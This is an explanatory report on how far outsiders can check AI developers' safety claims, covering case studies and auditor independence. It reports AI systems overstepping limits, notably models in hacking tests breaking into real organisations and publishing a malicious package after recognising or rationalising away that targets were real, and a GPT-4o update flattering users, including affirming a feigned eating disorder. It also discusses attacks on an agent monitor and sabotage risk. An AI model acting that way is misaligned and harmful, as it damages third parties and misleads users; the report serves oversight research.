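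Filters also vary between customers. Bowman and colleagues warn that many of their findings may not appear in ChatGPT, which can have instructions and filters that are absent when programmers access the model. A hospital should therefore be careful with a university's test of the "same" model, even if the university did everything correctly. It should be equally careful about assuming a clean result came from the model itself. If a filter blocked the dangerous answers, the hospital could lose that protection when the cloud provider changes the filter.

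Pre-release testers are also short of time. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work on Astra to fit the few days it had. Axios reports that testers often share a single connection with a limit on how many queries they can send, so they use up their queries before they have tried all their ideas. The hospital, however, can test a released model for as long as it likes before letting patients use it.

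More time won't solve every testing problem. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Tests of hacking ability are becoming expensive. Chris Canal of the testing company EquiStamp told Axios that he would have to buy details of unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, to make a sufficiently hard test.

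### Permission to test

A customer who tries to make a model misbehave may be breaking their contract with the developer. Developers' terms commonly forbid users from bypassing safety measures, and an automated monitor can't easily distinguish a hospital testing responses to suicidal patients from someone seeking advice on self-harm. If the developer suspended the account, the hospital could lose its working chatbot as well as the test.

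Independent researchers have less protection than large customers, because they have no large contract to bargain with. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor, Kevin Klyman and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and report flaws responsibly. Developers would also protect those researchers' accounts from suspension, for instance by letting universities vouch for them. The drawback is that criminals would claim to be researchers, so someone has to vouch for the real ones.

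American law gives limited protection to researchers who test AI models. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. But checking whether a chatbot encourages eating disorders may not count as security research under the policy, which also doesn't stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts. In 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a copyright exemption for research on generative AI, largely because it thought the obstacles came from companies' control over their platforms rather than from the copyright rule at issue.

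The hospital can solve most of its own problem by asking for three things before it signs the contract: written permission to run test attacks on its own chatbot, a separate account for those tests, and the right to publish the results. A large hospital group could get these terms, but a small clinic might not.

### Which claims a test can settle

One bad answer can disprove a claim that a model never does something, but no number of good answers can prove it. The table shows how this applies to four kinds of claim.

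| Claim | What would refute it | What a clean test supports |
|---|---|---|
| The model never encourages self-harm | One clear example | A limit on how often it does so in cases like those tested |
| The model withstands 99.79% of prompt injections | Far more successful attacks than that rate allows | A similar rate, for similar attacks |
| The model cannot help make a biological weapon | Specialists showing that it can | Very little, since refusals or filters may hide the ability |
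| Encryption protects the stored model | Nothing a user could learn by querying it | Nothing |

Claims about rates are harder to refute than they look. Suppose the hospital tries 300 prompt injections and five succeed. If each had a 0.21% chance of succeeding, as OpenAI's figure for Astra implies, five or more would succeed in about one in 2,000 such tests. But the hospital wrote its own attacks, so the result would show that the figure doesn't apply to them, not that OpenAI misreported its results. Learning that the figure doesn't apply may be more useful to a buyer than learning that OpenAI misreported it.

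Comparing models requires large tests. If one model gives dangerous answers 1% of the time and another 0.5%, the hospital would need about 4,700 conversations with each to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The hospital could use such a test to find out whether Astra behaves better than GPT-5.6 Sol with its own patients, but it still could not check the coding simulation behind OpenAI's claim that Astra is "better aligned".

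Querying a model also can't show how many failed tests came before the published one, whether managers overruled a warning, or what the developer's internal models are doing. METR had to get access to those models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to reach the findings summarised in its *Progress Report* (2026).

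## Whether developers' safety claims have held up when checked

People sometimes check a developer's claims closely enough to find out whether they are true. The five cases below involve a tool for spotting sepsis, a chatbot update, a test environment that was supposed to be sealed, a set of filters against biological weapons, and a judgement about how much AI was speeding up research. In the first four, the developer got something wrong. In the fifth, an outside reviewer agreed with the developer's main conclusion but doubted another of its claims.

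### A sepsis model that did worse in other hospitals

The oldest case involves software much simpler than a chatbot. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and patients do better when treatment starts early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software, released the Epic Sepsis Model, a formula that used information in a patient's record to score their risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Staff got an alert when the score passed a set level. Hundreds of American hospitals used the model.

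Epic had developed and tested its sepsis model on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic reported accuracy of 0.76 to 0.83. Accuracy here means the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so guessing would give 0.5. Fierce Healthcare traced the range to Epic's internal documentation and to data that Epic had reported with researchers from other health systems. The formula was proprietary, and hospitals had no independent test to compare with Epic's figures.

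Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) reported what they described as the first external validation of the model in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They examined records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, and found an accuracy of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At the alert level the hospital used, the model caught 33% of these cases and missed about 1,700. Only 12% of its alerts were correct, so staff got about seven false alarms for every correct one.

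Epic had not necessarily miscalculated. One of the researchers explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the two sides had defined sepsis differently. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors or patients. A later study points to the model's use of antibiotic orders as another possible reason for the discrepancy. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so the model's good score could partly reflect their suspicions. Such a model could score well in a test on old records but be of little help on the ward.

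The model's accuracy also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside results ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, the top of Epic's range. Epic's figure might therefore have been accurate for a given hospital, but the hospital could not have known that without testing the model on its own patients.

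Epic released a second version in November 2022. It uses a clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital can train it on its own past patients (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). Epic reported an accuracy of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) cites a Microsoft Teams meeting with Epic staff as the source for that range, so other hospitals would have found it about as hard to check as the claim about the first version. But this time the claim mostly held up. Across 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, the new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92 and beat the old one at every site.

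The researchers got that result after following Epic's recommendation to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available yet. This excluded 10% to 30% of the sepsis cases, depending on the site, and these patients were already very ill when they arrived. When the researchers set the alert level to catch 60% of the remaining cases, 74% to 87% of the alerts were still false.

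The correction also spread slowly, even though the fault was serious and had been published in a leading medical journal. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, Epic reported that 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version and more than 100 were still using the original. The hospitals that kept the original may have had good local results or may not have got round to replacing it.

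### A flattering model that passed its tests

OpenAI didn't announce its April 2025 update to GPT-4o in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes had left out too much. But people who use a product assume that the company has checked it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several checks OpenAI had run on the update. OpenAI used automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and safety tests that focused on malicious users and on subjects such as suicide. Experienced staff talked to the model to see how it felt to use. A small number of real users also tried the new version, and OpenAI compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users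 seemed to like the new version.

Some of the expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its change in tone. None explicitly reported sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and tell them what they want to hear. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time but had no test for it in its release process, so it had to weigh good measurements against the testers' vague unease. It went with the measurements, a decision it has since described as "the wrong call".

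The measurements were probably less reliable than they looked. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals, which it believes helped weaken another signal that had kept flattery in check. Its trial with real users also looked at the same kind of ratings. If a model learns to please people and the company then tests it by asking whether people are pleased, flattery will raise its score in both training and testing.

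The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, users' complaints and OpenAI's own monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, a process that took about 24 hours. The fault was so in public use for roughly three to five days. Some of the model's responses in that time were more serious than excessive praise. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about hunger and dizziness, and the model wrote them.

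Nearly all of this account comes from OpenAI, which chose how to describe what happened. The main facts are probably right, because companies have little reason to invent an embarrassing mistake. A fuller system card wouldn't have warned anyone about the sycophancy, because OpenAI had no test results on it to include. An auditor with access to the release records might have found the testers' remarks, but that would have helped only if the auditor took them more seriously than OpenAI did. Users found the fault quickly because hundreds of millions of them were trying the model at once, which was possible only after its release.

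OpenAI promised to add a sycophancy test and to treat problems of this kind as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was a tester's impression. It also promised to list known limitations when it announced an update. Outsiders can see whether OpenAI publishes these lists, but not whether it now listens to its testers' concerns, unless another failure makes the records public.

### A sealed test environment that was online

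In 2026 Anthropic believed that the models in some of its hacking tests were cut off from the internet. The tests ran in an environment provided by Irregular, an outside company, and Anthropic told the models that everything they saw was a simulation. But the two companies had misunderstood each other, and the machines were online. Like a deployer, Anthropic was relying on a safety property of another company's system that it hadn't checked, and anyone with a server on the internet was unknowingly relying on it too.

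Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what happened. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a machine on a made-up network to find a hidden piece of text. In six runs, they broke into real organisations instead:

- Claude Opus 4.7 was told to attack an invented company that shared its name with a real website. When it couldn't reach the invented one, it attacked the real one in four separate runs. It obtained passwords and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data.
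- Mythos 5 found instructions telling employees of an invented company to install a piece of software that didn't exist. It wrote a malicious program with that name and put it on PyPI, the public site from which programmers download Python software. The program was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose passwords Mythos 5 then used to get further in.
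- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets after failing to reach its own, and broke into one company's application.

The models reacted differently to signs that the targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real system, and carried on. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing the program would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real, but then convinced itself that the scene was staged, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. The research model, the newest of the three, stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic considers this consistent with newer models behaving better, but accepts that three isolated incidents can't establish that.

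Nobody noticed the incidents at the time. The earliest date from April, and Anthropic began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The first break-in went undiscovered for 84 to 113 days, depending on when in April it happened. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the first day of the review and had found all three incidents by the second. It told the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then hadn't detected anything.

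Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, since the models had been told they were offline. That is fair for most of what happened, but less so for Opus 4.7, which kept attacking after it stopped believing it was offline. Anthropic also writes that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked these attacks. Outsiders are no more able to check this new safety claim than they were to check whether the test environment was sealed.

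Anthropic promised to monitor its tests more closely and check outside suppliers more thoroughly, and said it was discussing an independent review with METR. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) adds that the company temporarily halted some training and reorganised. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic was the second large developer to disclose such break-ins within a month.

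Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, add Meta to the companies with a recent incident. They argue that the public knows about these failures only because the companies chose to disclose them, and they support a bill in Congress that would license independent organisations to check developers' safety work. Their point about disclosure fits Anthropic's case well, because the two organisations involved might still not know if the company had never searched its records or had kept quiet about what it found. It fits the OpenAI case less well, because Hugging Face had already noticed the attack and could have made it public whatever OpenAI did.

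### Filters that missed the contractors

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with ASL-3 protections, the most important of which were classifiers that block help with biological weapons. From that release until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anyone reading the release announcement would probably have assumed that the classifiers were running wherever people outside the company's staff used the model.

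The gap in the filters for contractors lasted eleven months and covered an average of about 400,000 conversations a day. The danger was smaller than if the filters had failed for the public, because a company can usually identify its contractors, and most people are not trying to make a weapon. But the filters exist to stop the few who are, and a gap this long, covering a large group of outsiders, could have given one of them many opportunities to get help.

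None of the usual outside checks would have found the fault, either. A university or hospital that tested the public version would have seen the classifiers working properly. A system card could have accurately described the classifiers and reported their scores without revealing the fault. Finding it would have required asking which conversations the classifiers covered and then examining the company's own traffic, as an auditor at AAL-2 or above might do.

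The public learnt of it from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, more than three months after the gap had closed. In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had been sceptical of such reports, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* he was impressed by how much Anthropic had revealed without having to. He would have expected mistakes at least as bad as these. His approval depended on Anthropic not having quietly left out the worst problems, which readers of the report can't check.

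### An early-warning threshold

The claim in the last case also comes from the August risk report. Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains it as the point at which the company's models help it make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its own AI development. In the report, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached the threshold, and that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was low.

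Customers, governments and competitors have reason to care whether this is true, because crossing the threshold is supposed to trigger stricter precautions. Investors do too, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. None of them could check it, because that requires knowing how fast the company's research is going and how fast it would have gone without AI, and the evidence for both is inside the company.

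METR did see some of that evidence, because Anthropic gave it a private version of the report and a large amount of other unpublished data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

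These two findings are compatible, because an early warning is meant to come before the danger. METR concluded only that Anthropic's denial was less certain than it looked, not that the threshold had been crossed. Two careful groups could disagree about this given the same data. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much. A threshold that depends on the size of that speedup will probably be disputed whenever a company gets close to it.

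Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automated AI research. It disclosed the update in its August report, among the changes to its policy since the previous risk report, and may have had good reasons for it. But a reader who wants to know whether the company has kept within its limits has to check both the measurement and the limit.

METR had been more critical of an earlier version of the argument. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "very low" for Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this rating, though the risk could still have been very low. When METR (2026) published its original and updated reviews in May, it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. An outside reviewer can therefore get a developer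 to improve its reasoning even when the developer's conclusion turns out to be roughly right.

McCandlish replied to the November review the same day, writing that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Some of these conclusions came from a separate METR assessment of the speed of Anthropic's research. He promised that the company would take new security measures and publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy. The models covered by METR's verdict were almost four months old when it appeared.

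### Claims that outside checks confirmed

Outside checks have sometimes supported developers' claims. In October 2025 METR examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 posed a very low, though not negligible, risk of sabotage, meaning that a model acts on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR read Anthropic's report both with and without redactions and agreed with its assessment (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). In November METR also agreed that the risk from automated research was low.

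These confirmations are weaker than a successful repeat of a measurement. METR judged that Anthropic's case was sound, and its judgment is valuable because its experts had seen private evidence. But nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe by running repeated trials. No sabotage has caused one so far, which is what people would expect whether the risk was one in a thousand or one in a million.

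The best evidence on claims that people can measure again comes from Epic's other products. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reviews 22 outside studies of the company's prediction tools, covering more than 2.3 million patients. The table compares Epic's own accuracy figures with the outside results, on the same scale as before.

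| What the tool predicts | Epic's figure | Outside figure |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden deterioration on a ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Unplanned return to hospital | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Two of Epic's six claims held up almost exactly, although only one study had looked at deaths in intensive care. The figure for unplanned returns was slightly too high, and the other three were much too high. Epic's claim about its deterioration tool was accurate when outsiders tested it on more than 540,000 patient encounters, so a buyer would have been wrong to distrust everything Epic published.

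All six outside figures are lower than Epic's, though two are only slightly lower. If each tool were equally likely to do better or worse in outside tests, all six would do worse only once in 64 times. This slightly overstates the evidence, because the tools have the same maker and outsiders sometimes tested several in the same hospital. But Epic trains its models on data from a small number of hospitals, and a model usually does best on patients like those it was trained on, so a company can publish honest figures that are nearly always too optimistic for its customers. The second sepsis model supports this explanation, since it was trained on each hospital's own patients and matched or exceeded Epic's range at three of the four health systems.

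Something similar could easily happen with chatbots. If a developer writes its own tests and improves its model until it does well on them, the model will tend to score better on those tests than on a hospital's own questions.

### Why known failures do not give a rate

The cases above don't show how often developers' safety claims are wrong, because nobody picked them at random. People write about a claim when it fails, but there is usually nothing to report when a filter works as described or a test environment really is sealed. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler made a similar point to businesses after the disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic in July. It wrote that two disclosures in nine days did not establish a pattern across the industry, but did show that the risk was no longer hypothetical.

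Counting only the claims whose outcomes are known can be misleading. Suppose, using invented numbers, that developers make 1,000 safety claims and 50 of them (5%) are false. If the public learns about 40% of the false claims and outsiders confirm 2% of the 950 true ones, there will be 20 known failures and 19 known successes. Anyone who looked only at those 39 claims would conclude that about half of all claims were false, ten times the real figure.

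Suppose instead that 500 of the 1,000 claims are false, but false claims are much harder to discover, so the public hears about only 4% of them, which is again 20 known failures. If outsiders confirm 3.8% of the 500 true claims, there are again 19 known successes. The public record would be identical in both cases, although 5% of the claims are false in the first and 50% in the second. To tell the two cases apart, we would need to know what share of false claims come to light, which nobody knows.

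Users discovered the flattering model within days because it affected nearly everyone who talked to it. Customers couldn't have seen the open test environment, which lasted about three months before Anthropic looked, or the gap in the filters, which lasted eleven months. Failures inside a developer are therefore probably underrepresented among the known cases, as are failures that harm people who never learn the cause. Deliberate deception may be underrepresented too. None of the five cases includes proof that anyone lied, but people who lie usually try harder to avoid discovery than people who make mistakes.

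Some safety claims are never clearly tested. xAI's adviser vouched for the testing of Grok 4 without giving results, so nobody could tell whether his claim held up.

Even an accurate count can mislead if people apply it to a different situation. Anthropic found six bad runs among 141,006 in which a model could have got online, or about one in 23,500. In AISI's hacking exercise, the figure was ten runs in 122, or about one in 12. The second rate is almost 2,000 times as high, though both exercises included Mythos 5. AISI had deliberately given its agents open internet access, whereas Anthropic counted every run in which access was possible, and many of those models may never have had a reason to use it. Both figures are correct, but a hospital could not use either to estimate how often its own chatbot will do something harmful.

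Patel and colleagues came closer to a usable rate by looking for every published outside study of one company's tools and including both good and bad results. But researchers choose which tools to study, and they may prefer the ones that doctors complain about. Several of the studies also covered unusual groups, such as cancer patients or people with HIV, for whom a general tool might do worse. Results for six prediction tools from one company also can't show how often Anthropic or OpenAI is right about a chatbot.

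Published confirmations of developers' claims can also be a selected group. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to block their review or remove any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and they did not change their conclusions. But when a developer has that right, a published review is weaker evidence, because readers can't know how many less favourable ones were never released.

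To estimate how often developers' safety claims are false, someone would have to list the claims, choose some at random, check each one chosen and publish every result. Nobody seems to have done this for AI developers. Sixty claims would be enough for a rough estimate. If three proved false, the best estimate would be 5%, and the true rate would probably lie between 1% and 14%. Many of the chosen claims would concern unpublished tests or internal models, so the checkers would need the developers' permission to see the evidence and a guarantee that they could publish whatever they found.

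## Whether an auditor can be independent of the developer it examines

A developer that lets an auditor see its private evidence can choose the auditor, pay it, limit what it sees and edit what it publishes. Even if nobody lies, the auditor could mislead the hospital if the developer picked it for its mild opinions or removed an important paragraph from its report.

### Choosing and paying

Anthropic and OpenAI choose who examines them, and experts told Reuters in October 2026 that this made them doubt the evaluators' independence. The choice matters most where competent people disagree. Suppose that ten evaluators would read the same evidence honestly, but three would call the risk low and seven would call it moderate. A developer that knew their earlier work could invite one of the three. The public would then get an honest report that most of the field would dispute, without hearing from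 the seven who disagreed.

METR, the evaluator with the deepest access so far, depends heavily on invitations from developers. METR's *Featured Research* lists 22 of its risk assessments and marks 19 as partnerships with the developer. The other three covered models that anyone could download, from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. METR has also advised developers on their safety frameworks, and in 2023 it published an early description of responsible scaling policies, which it called promising. When it reviews a report that Anthropic wrote under such a policy, it is judging a kind of document it helped to promote.

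METR doesn't seem to have lost access to Anthropic by criticizing it. In May 2026, METR publicly concluded that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support one of its ratings. Anthropic still let METR begin a much deeper investigation in August and gave it an office in October. This is good evidence about one well-known evaluator and one developer, but a small firm with no reputation might be treated worse.

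METR takes no payment for risk assessments, so no developer can threaten it by withholding a fee. It is funded by donations, and announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But developers give it access to models and free credit for using them, which it also spends on its other research. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know this privileged access "comes at a cost". An evaluator that lost access to new models would lose much of its work, however much money it had. Donors can also influence METR. They fund it to track, among other things, whether AI systems are improving themselves, which gives it some reason to find that question urgent.

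Commercial evaluators have more ordinary conflicts of interest. Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, was the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named, meaning that its staff work inside Anthropic. Accenture and Anthropic had announced a partnership in December 2025 to help businesses adopt Claude, so Accenture could lose far more from a quarrel with Anthropic than Faculty would lose from one cancelled evaluation. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had a similar conflict in 2000, when it earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and about $27 million for other work for the company. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence is critical because evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. He is surely right, but readers of Faculty's reports will still want to know what else Accenture sells to Anthropic or earns from Claude.

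### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Economists have tested what happens when companies stop choosing and paying their own auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat and published the results in 2013. Gujarat required many industrial plants to choose and pay a private auditor to measure their air and water pollution. The auditor's readings went to the regulator.

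The researchers took 473 plants and randomly put about half of them under new rules:

1. A plant got an auditor at random, so it couldn't look for a lenient one.
2. A central fund paid every auditor the same fee, which was high enough to cover proper measurements.
3. Independent technicians went back to some of the plants and repeated the readings.
4. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

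Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a common kind of air pollution, but repeat measurements found that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant had complied. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time also reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement came at least partly from better incentives and not just from better auditors.

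Plants under the new rules also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants. That would move a plant from the middle of the range to about 42nd out of 100, ranked from lowest emissions to highest. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an accurate report.

The Gujarat experiment is the best available evidence that it matters who chooses and pays an auditor, and it should worry anyone designing AI audits. The Illinois law has rules on conflicts of interest, but developers will still hire their own auditors, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

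Central payment would be fairly easy to copy. Each large developer could pay into a fund in proportion to its revenue, and the fund could pay the auditors. Random assignment would be harder to copy because few organisations can test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, whereas Gujarat had many firms that could measure smoke from a chimney. A central body could still choose the auditor, even from a list of three.

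Repeat checks would work only partly for AI audits. If a central body repeated one audit in five at random, an auditor that falsified ten reports would have about an 89% chance of having at least one checked. This would deter auditors from inventing test results or failing to run the tests they described. But while two readings of emissions from the same chimney can be compared directly, two honest experts may disagree about what the same evidence implies about the risk of a catastrophe. The public would then learn from a second opinion how uncertain the first was, but not which was right.

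The researchers also introduced random assignment, the central fee and the repeat checks together, so their results can't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. Gujarat had a regulator that could punish a plant after a bad report. The White House accord gives no agency that power, so AI developers might respond less to a truthful audit than the plants did.

### Limiting what the auditor sees

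In August 2026 METR and Redwood Research reported on the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, in which about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. According to Reuters, the researchers had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They noticed gaps in the data and told OpenAI, which provided a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit. If they had kept to their original plan, they would have described the attack from an incomplete record.

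The researchers praised the access they eventually got, and the gaps may well have been accidental. But an accidental gap can mislead an auditor as badly as a deliberate one. An auditor can ask for missing records only if it notices they are missing, and these researchers had enough time and experience to notice.

Auditors can do narrower jobs with less access. One employee of METR and one of Redwood spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents for misbehaviour. They found several new weaknesses, which METR reported on 22 October. They didn't need a complete history of the company, because a successful attack demonstrates a weakness even if the developer has withheld other information. An auditor would need to see much more to report that nothing is wrong.

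Developers have a real reason to limit evaluators' access. Reuters reported that they fear embedded evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals. It also reported that the companies and evaluators had discussed having a developer's employees watch the evaluators work, and barring people embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. In August, METR, an evaluator, disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

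If a colleague sits in on an auditor's interviews, an employee who thinks managers ignored a safety warning is unlikely to say so. Limiting each evaluator to one developer would protect secrets, but it would use up scarce specialists and make it harder for anyone to compare companies. Developers could instead let the same organisation work at several companies with a separate team for each, as law firms sometimes do for competing clients.

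### Editing what the auditor publishes

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One source said Anthropic's position seemed to have softened by 8 October.

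Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, their conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports until the two sides have a working relationship. OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports. It said that it removes confidential information and that evaluators can disclose whether it removed anything major.

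Reuters also saw a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. OpenAI's reply is compatible with such a contract, but the contract could still give a developer a lot of control, because nearly everything an auditor learns inside a company is confidential. If the auditor may publish any conclusion but needs consent for each piece of evidence, the developer can reduce a detailed report to its conclusions by withholding consent.

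OpenAI influenced the report on the Hugging Face attack more subtly. It removed non-public information, and METR and Redwood changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after hearing its comments, although they said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They admitted that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

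Any auditor that depends on developers' invitations has a reason to soften its language, because a harsh report could lead developers to refuse future investigations. Few auditors would admit this, and those who did deserve credit. Their worry was also reasonable, since the public could end up knowing less if every developer refused. An auditor whose contract guaranteed full editorial control would still have this incentive. A legal duty to admit auditors would remove it, because the developer could no longer respond to a harsh report by refusing the next visit.

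More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a public letter asking that evaluators have, at minimum, independent control of their findings, broad access to developers and protection from retaliation. METR added its own proposals on 14 October, according to a later Reuters story. It wants developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to let evaluators be open about redactions and limits on their access. Timely publication matters because a developer that can't veto a report could still delay it for months while deciding what to remove.

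### Anthropic's three tiers

The day after METR published its proposals, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have. It also described three tiers for outside evaluators.

| Tier | What the evaluator sees | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio) | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
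| Second | More information | Its findings without approval, subject to redactions that it can challenge publicly |
| Third (METR) | Nearly as much as an employee | Much the same as in the second tier |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom to publish afterwards. This is a sensible way to build trust, but a new evaluator then writes its first report while hoping for better terms from the company it is reviewing. A favourable report from this first tier therefore deserves more caution than one from METR. Readers also need to know which tier a report came from, since both kinds could be labelled independent evaluation.

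METR's terms with Anthropic meet several of METR's own conditions. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, and it can ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how Anthropic's models are built. METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the missing information. Anthropic is also encouraging its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues working on similar risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report.

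METR can't see customer data, legal advice or the design of the models. The first two exclusions are reasonable. The third is more questionable, because a new design might let a model do more of its reasoning in a form that people can't read, which would make misbehaviour harder to detect. METR might notice the effect without being able to find the cause. The restriction also prevents this arrangement from reaching the third AI Assurance Level, at which an auditor can examine any system in the company.

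### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares METR's team to the inspectors that regulators station permanently inside the largest banks. METR is better placed in one respect, because it can publish its conclusions. American bank examiners' reports are mostly confidential, so depositors can't read what the examiners think of their bank.

In most other respects, bank examiners are in a stronger position than METR. They have a legal right to be in the bank and can demand documents, and their agencies can order a bank to change what it does or fine it if it refuses. METR is at Anthropic by invitation and can only publish. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs points out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that big banks also get larger teams, with staff who rotate. He expects six people to spend most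 of their time keeping up with the documents. Another security specialist, John Strand, welcomed the arrangement as the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

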